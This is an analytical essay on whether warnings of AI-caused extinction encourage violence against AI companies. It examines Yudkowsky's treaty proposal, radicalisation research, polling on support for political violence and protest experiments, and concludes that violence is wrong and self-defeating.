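Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the criticism on Twitter, in a reply later reposted as *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He wrote that all laws and treaties rest on force and that he had simply been open about the force behind his own proposal. He distinguished lawful force from what people ordinarily mean by violence, such as shooting a city councillor over planning rules. He said he meant that the allies should go ahead with a strike even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate, not that they should use nuclear weapons first. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to attack a country that had never signed the agreement, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished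 Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

Yudkowsky was addressing governments, so describing the article as a call for violence is misleading if that suggests vigilantes. The Vice headline is closer to the text, but he preferred some risk of nuclear war, not war itself, to letting the training run go ahead. Not every misreading was malicious. The person who reposted his reply thought that readers could easily get the wrong impression without prompting, and that some probably had.

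A comment below that post is better evidence for Weiss-Blatt's argument than the article is, because it shows at least one reader reasoning, in theory, from extinction to violence. The commenter argued that non-violence generally works better, but added that for someone who expects imminent doom, "violent activity may be rational".

The article's hopelessness may have been more dangerous than its mention of airstrikes. In his 2023 reply, Yudkowsky said he didn't expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die. A frightened reader could easily conclude that lawful politics was useless. By April 2026 he was more hopeful. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes telling the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that AI built abroad would be just as deadly. They later added limits on chip exports, and he was amazed that his words might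 have had any effect. He also warns "impressionable young people" that opponents are taunting them to turn violent because violence would help the opponents' own side.

### From opinion to action

Very few people with radical opinions act on them. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko based their "two-pyramids" model on this difference between opinion and action. One pyramid ranks people by what they think about a cause and the other by what they do for it. Each level usually contains fewer people than the one below.

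| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Terrorist: uses violence against civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence is justified | Radical: breaks the law for the cause, sometimes violently |
| Second | Believes in the cause but doesn't justify violence | Activist: takes legal, non-violent action |
| Base | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing |

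People can skip levels, and can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Some join a terrorist group because they love a member or want excitement, and learn its ideas afterwards. The model is crude in a way that matters for AI, because it classes both someone who blocks a door and someone who sets fire to a building as "radical".

*Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2014) used British polls to estimate the gap between justifying violence and committing it. In July 2005, just after the London bombings, 5% of 500 British Muslims polled said that further suicide attacks in Britain would be justified. That would be about 50,000 of the country's roughly one million Muslim adults. Police had made only several hundred terrorism-related arrests since September 2001, so by this estimate about one in a hundred of those who justified such attacks had moved to violence.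 The estimate is rough because the 5% represents only 25 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 7% from sampling error alone, and because people can be arrested for terrorism-related offences without having carried out an attack.

The corresponding rate for people who merely believe in a threat is much lower. In a 2004 poll, 80% of British Muslims thought that the war on terrorism was a war on Islam. Several hundred arrests amount to fewer than one in a thousand of them. This group is a closer parallel to people who think AI could cause extinction, most of whom have never said that violence is justified. The rate for AI may be lower still, because jihadists had organisations that urged them to kill, while PauseAI and Stop AI forbid violence.

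These figures show that a belief can be a very weak predictor of violence even when some violent people hold it. Weiss-Blatt's argument could still be right, because it requires only a few attackers. The figures also don't show whether a larger audience would mean more attackers. If the proportion of believers who attack stayed the same, doubling the number of believers would double the number of attackers. But people who pick up the idea from a news report may be less committed than those who sought it out, and the proportion would then fall.

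Lone attackers are the hardest cases for the model, because no group drew them from opinion into action. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, suggest there may be two types. "Disconnected-disordered" attackers, such as Kaczynski, are loners with a grievance and often a mental illness. "Caring-compelled" attackers are normal, sociable people who feel other people's suffering unusually strongly. Their example of the second type is Clayton Waagner, an opponent of abortion who turned to action when he held his stillborn granddaughter. He closed clinics across the United States with anthrax threats.

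AI-safety activists should worry more about Waagner's type, because they too ask people to care about an enormous number of deaths. Opposition to abortion may be the closest parallel to their cause. Many opponents sincerely believe that clinics kill children, and a few have bombed clinics for that reason, but nearly all have stayed peaceful. *You can't trust violence* suggests that movements usually turn violent because of oppression, not ideology, but acknowledges the bombings as a counterexample.

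### Responsibility for the warnings

The people giving the warnings can foresee that someone might turn violent. Weiss-Blatt herself notes that PauseAI and Stop AI forbid "even joking about violence", a rule they would have little reason to make unless they saw some danger. But they can't foresee who will turn violent. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave, but says nobody can expect them to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is.

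Foreseeing harm isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. A reporter who reveals that a company is poisoning a river can foresee that an angry reader might attack the company's director, but few people would want her to drop the story. Whether she deserves blame for an attack depends on how much the public needs the information and whether she could have reported it more safely.

How people should talk about extinction therefore depends partly on whether the warning is true. If AI might kill everyone, staying silent could lead to far more deaths than any attacker would cause, but if the danger is imaginary, the warnings frighten vulnerable people for nothing. Weiss-Blatt calls the talk of extinction "misleading". Her case for speaking differently is much weaker without that judgement, but she has to defend it separately, because the risk that a belief will lead someone to violence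 is no evidence that the belief is false.

A true warning can still be harmful. *You can't trust violence* presents AI's "unacceptable risks" as simply a fact and not a violent ideology. A reader objected that dangerous ideologies also treat their core beliefs as facts, and that an ideology's safety depends on how its followers behave.

If people were to blame for any violence that their warnings could foreseeably cause, AI executives would be to blame too. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), the document Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying cites a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This doesn't show that Amodei caused the fear, since people often cite an authority for something they already believe. But a critic who blames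 Yudkowsky for the attack can't easily excuse Amodei. Abrams is more consistent in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026). She thinks apocalyptic claims by technology leaders, including Altman, may also create an urge to act, and that the slowness of democracy makes this urge worse.

Amodei and Altman describe a danger, whereas Stop AI's founders also named culprits, and that difference matters. The group accused OpenAI of attempted murder, and Reichstadter wrote of the company, "These people want to see you dead." People can support a treaty without believing this, so activists could stop saying it without weakening their case.

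Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* makes a broader recommendation. If it were applied to the forecasts themselves, some speakers would have to hide what they believe, and executives would have to play down risks that the public has good reason to know about. McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, suggests that the best way to reduce violent action may be to give up on changing radical opinions. Activists could follow that advice by keeping the warning and adding that lawful action can still work and that violence would be wrong and useless. The weaker version of Weiss-Blatt's conclusion, that activists should choose their words more carefully, is therefore reasonable, but her argument doesn't show that they should stop warning people.

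### Other explanations for the violence

Veilleux-Lepage's "accountability gap" is a rival explanation for the violence. AI systems can do serious harm without any identifiable person having decided to do it. If an algorithm rejects someone's benefits claim, for example, its designers may never have heard of the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage argues in *Beyond Misuse* that anger at such harms is directed at visible people and places, such as chief executives, data centres and the local politicians who approve them. When executives hire more guards, attackers may instead target people who are easier to reach.

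This fits the Indianapolis shooting fairly well, because the victim was a local politician with little protection. It fits the attack on Altman's home less well, because someone who fears extinction already has specific people to blame, and the harm hasn't happened yet. Veilleux-Lepage therefore treats fear of extinction as a separate, "prospective" grievance. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people experience the anxieties and harms he describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. So he claims only that such grievances are necessary for this kind of violence, not that they are sufficient.

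Another explanation for the violence is the industry's own confidence. Experts told The National that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. In an interview quoted by AlterNet, Veilleux-Lepage added that the changes are happening too fast for people to build resilience. Both this and Weiss-Blatt's explanation could be true, since a prediction of extinction is most frightening to someone who also thinks that nobody can stop AI. But the claim that nobody can stop it comes mainly from the industry, while activists who campaign for a pause tell people that it can be stopped.

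Personal crisis may explain more than warnings of extinction do about who becomes violent. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* summarises work by the terrorism researchers Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij, who found that lone attackers usually begin with a private grievance. An ideology then gives the grievance a meaning and a target. In such cases, the warnings may have more influence on who is attacked than on whether an attack happens, though that influence would still be serious for a target such as Altman.

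The last explanation is imitation of Luigi Mangione. Moreno-Gama's remark about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs" is direct evidence that he had the killing of Brian Thompson in mind. Public approval of that killing may have made copying it more attractive. Veilleux-Lepage cites a poll taken a week after Thompson's death in which 41% of voters under 30 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune (2026) found that comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly sided with the attacker. The Soufan Center surveyed posts more systematically and found "limited but notable" support, much less than Mangione had received. Imitation could explain why an attacker chose a chief executive, but not why he chose the head of an AI company.

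These explanations can all be partly true of the same person. With more cases, researchers could start to tell them apart by looking for different things in attackers' histories.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is important |
|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction | Attackers took up the fear before showing any other interest in violence |
| Accountability gap | Attackers had suffered or seen harm from AI and found nobody to hold responsible |
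| Talk of inevitability | Attackers had concluded that nothing lawful could stop AI |
| Personal crisis | Attackers were already in distress, and some had fixed on other targets before |
| Imitation | Attacks cluster after famous ones and copy their targets or methods |

### Activist groups as a path or an outlet

If warnings of extinction frighten people, activist groups could either draw them towards violence or steer them away from it. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made non-violent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

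Kirchner's case is the best evidence for a path from activism to violence. He moved from PauseAI to the more confrontational Stop AI, and in November 2025, according to Stop AI, he renounced non-violence and assaulted a member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money. But PauseAI US had thrown him out, and Stop AI expelled him after the assault and warned the police and the major AI companies. The two groups may have been unable to restrain him, rather than having made him violent. Stop AI's warnings also show that a group can be useful even when it fails as a peaceful outlet, because its members may notice a dangerous person before anyone else does.

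Research on other movements gives only limited support to the idea of a path from activism to violence. In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) asked people in the United States and Ukraine how ready they were to take legal, peaceful action and, separately, illegal or violent action. The two kinds of readiness were correlated but distinct. The results gave "only mixed support" to the popular idea of a conveyor belt from activism to radicalism.

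A 2010 study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, which McCauley and Moskalenko describe, compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. The radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest. This could mean that protest served as an outlet, or that peaceful people preferred to protest. The groups were small, and the researchers interviewed 20 of the radicals but relied on court records and news reports for the terrorists.

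The effect may depend on how others respond to the protest. The sociologist Donatella della Porta studied underground groups in Italy, Germany and the Basque Country, as well as al-Qaeda. She found that violence tends to emerge from escalating conflict, especially when non-violent activism is failing or the authorities suppress it. If the same is true of AI activism, groups like PauseAI will be a better outlet while politicians are still willing to meet them. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), a restatement of their model, McCauley and Moskalenko recommend that governments promote non-violent activism.

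On balance, the evidence suggests that activism gives most people an outlet that makes violence less likely, but it doesn't rule out that activism leads a few people towards violence. A better test would compare people who join an activist group with similar people who want to join but have no local chapter. Researchers could measure readiness for violence among both at the start and again a year later. If it fell only among those who joined, that would be good evidence that activism works as an outlet.

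The researchers couldn't use actual attacks as the measure, because attacks are too rare. Suppose 5 in 100,000 people who had no chapter to join would attack someone, and joining one doubled the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 470,000 people in each group. Readiness for violence is a poor substitute, because most people who say they would use violence never do, but it is common enough to measure.

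## What surveys show about fear of AI and support for violence

GNET quotes a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* as finding a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults.

This seems to support Weiss-Blatt's view that frightened people may come to think violence is justified. But "robust" normally means that an association survives changes to the details of the analysis, not that it is large. If 4% of fearful people and 3% of everyone else supported violence, the difference would be statistically significant with 5,000 people in each group, even though 96% of the fearful people did not support violence.

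### Which fear

"Technological fear" is also a broad term. AI-safety activists mainly fear extinction, but other fears are more common among the public. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 76% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance and 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found that 49.2% of respondents were afraid of AI replacing people at work and 50.7% were afraid of companies tracking their data.

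Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary widely. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) gives a much higher figure than YouGov's 41%. Opinion may have changed between the two polls. It is also easier to agree that AI *could threaten* survival than to worry that it *will cause* the end of humanity. If the higher figure is roughly right, the fear is far too common to help identify potential attackers.

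Each fear could relate to violence differently. Someone who worries about surveillance probably already distrusts the government, which might make violence against officials easier to justify. That alone could produce the association in the 2026 study, even if people who fear extinction were no more violent than anyone else. Researchers can measure the fears separately. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur, 2025) surveyed 1,151 adults on nine dimensions of anxiety about AI, with separate items for job loss and a revolt of the machines.

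Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology* came closer to measuring hostility towards AI companies. It combined attitudes to social media, AI and modern life into a single anti-technology scale and tested it on two samples of Americans. The scale predicted support for "contentious actions against tech companies". Political scientists usually count boycotts and marches as contentious, so people who support such actions don't necessarily support violence. A person could also score high on the scale mainly because they dislike social media.

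Neither finding shows that fear of extinction in particular is linked to support for violence. Most people who worry about AI seem to want moderate measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. By the standard of public opinion, PauseAI's demand is therefore less radical than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

### How many Americans support political violence

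Researchers at the University of California, Davis have surveyed the same panel of Americans every year since 2022. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.6% of respondents thought violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 20 political aims, up from 32.3% in 2024. The questionnaire defined violence as physical force that could cause pain or injury. Respondents' stated willingness to commit violence themselves barely changed, and the study's preprint reported no change in the share who were highly willing.

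Support for political violence then fell. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* page lists a preprint titled "Decreased support for political violence in the United States in mid-2026". *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to harm people also fell across the political spectrum.

Gallup's 2025 figure is less than half the Davis figure. Maese and Ritter report in *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* that 16% of more than 20,000 adults said it was "sometimes OK" to use violence for a political goal. Gallup asked similar questions in 1970 and 1995 and got about the same result.

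Much of the gap comes from the number of aims on the Davis list. Someone who rejects violence for 19 aims and accepts it for one counts as a supporter. If 2% of people supported violence for each aim, and support for one aim were independent of support for another, 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third of the population, would support it for at least one. Real answers are not independent, but the length of the list still affects the total. Using 17 aims instead of 20, the Davis researchers had put the 2024 figure at 26.2%.

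Survey results also depend on which aims respondents are asked about. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to justify violence for at least one aim in 2022, but attributed this difference to the particular aims listed. Fewer than 3% of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes, and the parties did not differ. A single question about violence to prevent human extinction would therefore be much more informative about support for violence over AI than a total across unrelated causes.

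### Vague questions and careless answers

Someone who says violence is "sometimes OK" might be thinking of a murder, a scuffle at a protest or the American Revolution. Maese and Ritter warn that general questions may overstate support for violence, because far fewer people accept political assault or murder when asked about them specifically.

*Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), by the political scientist Sean Westwood and three colleagues, reports four survey experiments with 4,904 people. The researchers described specific attacks and checked whether respondents had taken in basic details, and they found that some apparent supporters of violence had not been paying attention. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% across earlier estimates.

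In September 2025, for *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, Ryan Kennedy put two questions from a University of Chicago survey to 520 people, then had an AI interviewer ask them to explain their answers. A second round, with 502 people, did the same for two YouGov questions. According to Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?*, software then separated real support for violent tactics from non-violent interpretations of the questions. Kennedy's preliminary results also suggest that the original polls overstated support for violence.

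In YouGov's polling, support for political violence depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), a survey of 1,115 adult citizens in late April, 11% said there were times when assassinating political officials would be justified to protect the country from "radical extremists", but only 4% thought it appropriate to threaten violence against political opponents. Hardly anyone can believe that a threat is worse than a murder, so respondents must have had a different situation in mind when they answered the first question.

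Low figures for violence are only partly reassuring. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence* reports much more support for intimidation than for violence, and employees of AI companies have already received threats. General questions may also fail to detect hatred of particular people. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes research that asked people to name the one person causing the most harm to America. Many supported aggression, or even violence, against that person. Some people might name the head of an AI company.

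Careless answers can also distort the relationship between fear and support for violence. Westwood and his colleagues found that such answers inflated the relationship between support for violence and other characteristics about fourfold. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 respondents answer carefully and 100 tick boxes at random. Among the careful respondents, 3% support violence whether or not they have the fear, so the two are unrelated. Among the random ones, half say they have the fear, and half say they support violence, whether or not they report the fear.

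| Invented example | Apparent support among those reporting the fear | Apparent support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fear: 10% of careful respondents have it | 19.8% | 5.7% |
| Common fear: 70% of careful respondents have it | 6.5% | 10.3% |

The careless respondents make up more than a third of those who report the rare fear, so that fear appears to more than triple support for violence. They are also overrepresented among people who say they do not have the common fear, which makes that fear appear to reduce support. Carelessness could therefore create an association or hide one. Researchers can check by removing inattentive respondents and seeing whether the association remains.

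### Violence against technology companies

No pollster appears to have published a survey about the attack on Altman's home. YouGov's April survey, conducted less than three weeks after that attack, included several questions about a different one, a shooting outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner. In that survey, 13% said violence could sometimes be justified to hold the government or politicians accountable, and 5% said they might ever use it themselves. Neither question measured attitudes toward violence against a company.

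The polls closest to this topic are about Elon Musk. In 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which studies online extremism, and a Rutgers University laboratory surveyed 1,264 American adults. Beliefnet reports that 39.8% found destroying Tesla dealerships acceptable to some degree. According to Isegoria's *The psychological roots of "assassination culture"*, 31% said that murdering Musk would be at least "somewhat justified", and 38% said the same about Donald Trump. Musk was working for Trump's administration at the time, so politics, rather than technology, probably explains much of this hostility.

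NCRI's method also tends to produce high figures. In a later survey, according to Fox News, respondents rated how justified an act of violence was from zero to six, and NCRI counted any answer above zero as at least some justification. Someone who chose one, perhaps because they didn't want to rule anything out, was counted the same as someone who chose "completely justified". A person answering at random would have a six-in-seven chance of counting as a supporter. If a tenth of respondents did that, they would add almost nine percentage points to the total.

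There also seems to be no published survey of AI-safety activists' views on violence. Such a survey would be more relevant to the accusation against the groups than any national poll, but hard to do well. Activists who supported violence would have good reason to hide it, especially if their group had handed out the questionnaire. If 1% of members supported violence, a survey of 500 would include about five supporters, and a few joking or careless answers could double that number.

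### Online reactions to the attack on Altman

With no poll available, journalists turned to social media. In *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, Roytburg (2026) described a generational divide. Older commentators mostly expressed regret and wished Altman well. Comments on Instagram and TikTok, which she treated as younger parts of the internet, included "He's not scared enough" and "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG".

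Comments are a poor guide to what young people think. Most people who see a post never comment on it, and those who do may be unusually angry or trying to be funny. One person can comment many times, and platforms tend to show the comments that get the most reactions. A reader usually can't tell how old a commenter is or which country they live in. Roytburg also compared professional commentators, who have reputations to protect, with people who are often anonymous, which may explain some of the difference she attributed to age.

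The Soufan Center (2026) reported a rise in threatening posts in May, but the rise is hard to interpret for similar reasons. More people may have been making threats, or the same people may have been posting them more often.

Attitudes to violence probably do differ by age. Maese and Ritter found that age was the strongest predictor of thinking political violence is sometimes OK, and people aged 18 to 29 were the most likely to say so. The figure reached 45% among men of that age who often or always felt lonely. Even in this group, most did not say this, whereas a reader of the comments under posts about Altman would have expected near-unanimous approval.

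Young people are also increasingly hostile to AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a poll in which the share of Gen Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. Fear of extinction may have little to do with this anger. Alex Hanna, who studies AI's social effects, told Roytburg that most people angry at AI were "regular consumers" who had been promised something better. A Gallup researcher partly blamed the job market.

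### Whether fear causes support for violence

Fear of technology and support for violence could be associated without either causing the other, partly because both may vary with age. If young people are more afraid of AI and more tolerant of violence than older people, the two will be correlated in a national sample. Researchers can adjust for age, but other shared causes are harder to adjust for. In *Who Supports Political Violence?*, Armaly and Enders found that the strongest predictors of support were a sense of victimhood, authoritarianism, populism and white identity, while anxiety and powerlessness were also related to it. People who feel victimized and powerless may well fear AI too.

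Social media use could be another cause of both fear of AI and support for violence. NCRI's *Killing With Applause* (2024) found that heavier users were more likely to think the killing of Brian Thompson was at least somewhat justified. Heavy users presumably also see more warnings about AI. Support for violence could also lead to fear of AI, if people who already favour violence against the rich come to fear AI because billionaires control it.

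Some of the support for violence that is attributed to fear may also come from anger. In an experiment on reactions to terrorism, Wayne (2023), *Terrified or Enraged?*, found that anger did more than fear to increase support for retaliation. If this is also true of AI, messages that name culprits, as those of Stop AI's founders did, would be more dangerous than messages that only describe a threat.

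Following the same people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, because it can show which attitude changed first. The Davis researchers compared their panel's answers in 2022 and 2023 and found that support for violence rose for 14.2% of people and fell for 19.9%. Support was more likely to have risen among people who said "I gave up on politics." This fits Veilleux-Lepage's view that violence becomes more attractive when people think institutions can't help them. But something else, such as losing a job, may have caused people both to give up on politics and to become more supportive of violence. Adding a few questions about AI to the panel survey would show whether people who become afraid of extinction later become more supportive of violence.

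National trends offer a rougher test. In mid-2026, the Davis researchers recorded a fall in support for violence while hostility to AI was growing. That fall would be surprising if fear of AI strongly increased support for violence, although other influences could have outweighed the effect of fear.

Even proof that fear of AI changes attitudes toward violence would not show that it leads people to act. The 5% who told YouGov that they might use violence against the government or politicians represent more than ten million American adults, and almost none of them will. Surveys can also miss the people most likely to act. Moreno-Gama was still arguing against violence in his January interview, so a poll that week might well have recorded him as an opponent of it.

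## What experiments and campaign studies show about violence and labels

Polls can show how many people approve of violence, but not how an attack affects the movement the attacker claims to serve. Experiments come closer to measuring that effect. Researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a protest report that differ in one detail, then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond chance comes from that detail. Most of these experiments concern climate change, racism or animal rights, so whether a result applies to AI depends on why it occurred.

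### Extreme tactics and public support

In 2018 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg studied a case in which violence seemed unlikely to backfire. Their 800 participants read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, support for them fell and support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists had no such effect, because participants already thought them extremely unreasonable, according to Stanford News (2018).

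Violence can therefore increase support for even an unpopular target. White nationalists gained support when their opponents attacked them, and they are surely more widely despised than AI companies, which many Americans dislike. The result also suggests that groups seen as reasonable have the most to lose from violence, which is a bigger worry for PauseAI than for Stop AI.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments on left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The researchers called a protest "extreme" if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so the term covered blocking a highway as well as vandalism. Extreme actions reduced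 support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. Participants thought the actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and identified with them less.

Feinberg and colleagues call this a dilemma because the same actions can also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions. The experiments don't measure that benefit, since participants read about the protest whether or not a newspaper would have covered it. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) shows how large it can be. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least a hundred times the size of any protest by Just Stop Oil, a small British group that disrupted traffic and sporting events. Just Stop Oil still got more press coverage that month.

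Few people who noticed Just Stop Oil learned what it wanted. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, reasonably accurately. PauseAI's demand is at least as complicated, and people would probably understand it no better if the group blocked roads.

Researchers disagree about whether dislike of disruptive protesters reduces support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which extreme protests reduced support for a climate group but made people more concerned about the climate. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four kinds of protest on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens and found lower support for climate policies as well as for the movement. In Britain, 16% of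 the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, but 82% thought climate change important. A protest researcher writing in Waging Nonviolence (2022) also found no loss of support for the group's policies, but added that tactics verging on violence have more often reduced public support for movements.

A British team used real news articles about environmental protests instead of invented ones. Its preliminary results, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, suggest that the articles made readers slightly more supportive of climate policy but less inclined to call themselves environmentalists.

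The loss of support for the group is the most consistent of these findings and the most likely to hold for AI. The findings on support for the cause are harder to apply. Most British people made up their minds about climate change long ago, so one more protest has little effect on their views. Far fewer people have a settled view on whether AI could cause extinction, and hearing of the idea for the first time because of a firebombing may affect their views more.

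### How a radical flank can help moderates

A *radical flank* is the part of a movement that uses or defends more extreme tactics than the rest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in which a radical flank increased support for a movement's moderates. If extreme tactics make people dislike a movement, we would expect its moderates to lose support instead.

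Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demand separately, but described the second, moderate group in the same words to everyone. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical tactics were blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, they were damaging fossil-fuel companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. The radical demands were an end to all use of animal products and an end to fossil fuels within a year.

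| First group's tactics and demand | Support for the moderate animal-rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

On average, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the animal-rights experiment and 3.8 points in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. If one person read about radical tactics and another read about moderate ones, the person who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

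In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times the moderates' gain. These opposite effects explain how violence can hurt a movement in one study and help moderates in another. The 2018 experiment measured support for the people who had been violent. The 2022 experiments also measured support for a peaceful group, which looked less radical to readers who could compare it with a more extreme one.

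That benefit depends on readers treating the groups as separate. If they see one movement, the moderates may share the blame. The 2022 experiments made the groups easy to tell apart, because participants read about them one after the other and nobody tried to link them. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. Garry Tan did something like this when he called the man accused of attacking Altman's home a "PauseAI member". Even a neutral headline about "anti-AI groups" makes the contrast harder to see.

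A radical demand lowered support for the first animal-rights group by 1.93 points, twice as much as radical tactics did, and did not reliably help the moderates. The first group's radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when its demand was moderate, but by only 0.05 points when its demand was radical. That difference could be chance (*p* = 0.064), though the climate results were in the same direction. Stop AI combines civil disobedience with a demand for a permanent ban, so PauseAI may gain little from being compared with it.

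Other evidence on radical flanks is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, participants read invented newspaper articles. In a British experiment with 485 participants, a radical flank increased support for moderates who opposed cuts to a university's sustainable catering. In an American experiment on fracking with 455 participants, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

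Herbert Haines (1984) found that moderate American civil-rights organisations received more outside money as Black radicals became prominent in the 1960s. The radicals may have made the moderates more appealing to donors, but the moderates were also winning major victories in those years, which could also explain the increase. Activists may also turn radical because moderates are attracting all the support, which would make the radicals look like the cause of a success that came before them.

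Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might benefit from drawing attention to a flank with more radical tactics. Drawing attention to a violent flank would be a poor strategy for an AI-safety group even without the moral case against violence. The benefit to moderates was small, and it came from readers who had just seen the two groups described side by side. Every participant also read about another group first, so the results don't show that moderates do better with a violent flank than with none.

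### Violence in real campaigns

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Non-violent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, led newspapers and politicians to talk about civil rights, while violence by protesters led them to talk about crime and order. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%.

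Riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. The riots might have been more common where white voters were already turning to the Republicans, so Wasow used rain as a natural experiment, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil. Rain keeps people indoors, which made riots less likely. He estimated that the riots moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. The estimate assumes that rain in April affected votes in November only through the riots. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties under a few storms provide less evidence than hundreds of independent cases would.

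Violence doesn't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the city's 1992 riot.

The change of subject that Wasow describes is the part of his research most likely to apply to AI. After the attack on Altman's home, journalists and officials discussed executives' safety and activists' rhetoric, which left less room for arguments for a treaty. Wasow's vote estimates don't apply, because one firebombing isn't comparable to a wave of riots and American parties have not divided over AI as they had over civil rights.

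Activists who argue for non-violence often cite Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth (2008), who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In their 2011 book of the same name, Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the gap mainly to the number of participants. The average non-violent campaign had about 200,000 active participants, four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people are able and willing to march than to fight. Large and varied crowds also make it more likely that soldiers, officials and business leaders will change sides.

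Critics object that the researchers classified campaigns as non-violent if participants relied mainly on unarmed methods, even when the campaigns included riots or had armed allies, as many did. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries. If riots helped some of the campaigns classified as non-violent to win, the 53% success rate overstates what strictly peaceful protest achieves.

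Selection bias is a more serious problem. People may take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless, in which case violent campaigns would fail more often even if violence were just as effective. Small peaceful movements that governments crushed early are also less likely to appear in the historical record. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for factors such as government repression, but they could not randomly assign campaigns to use violence.

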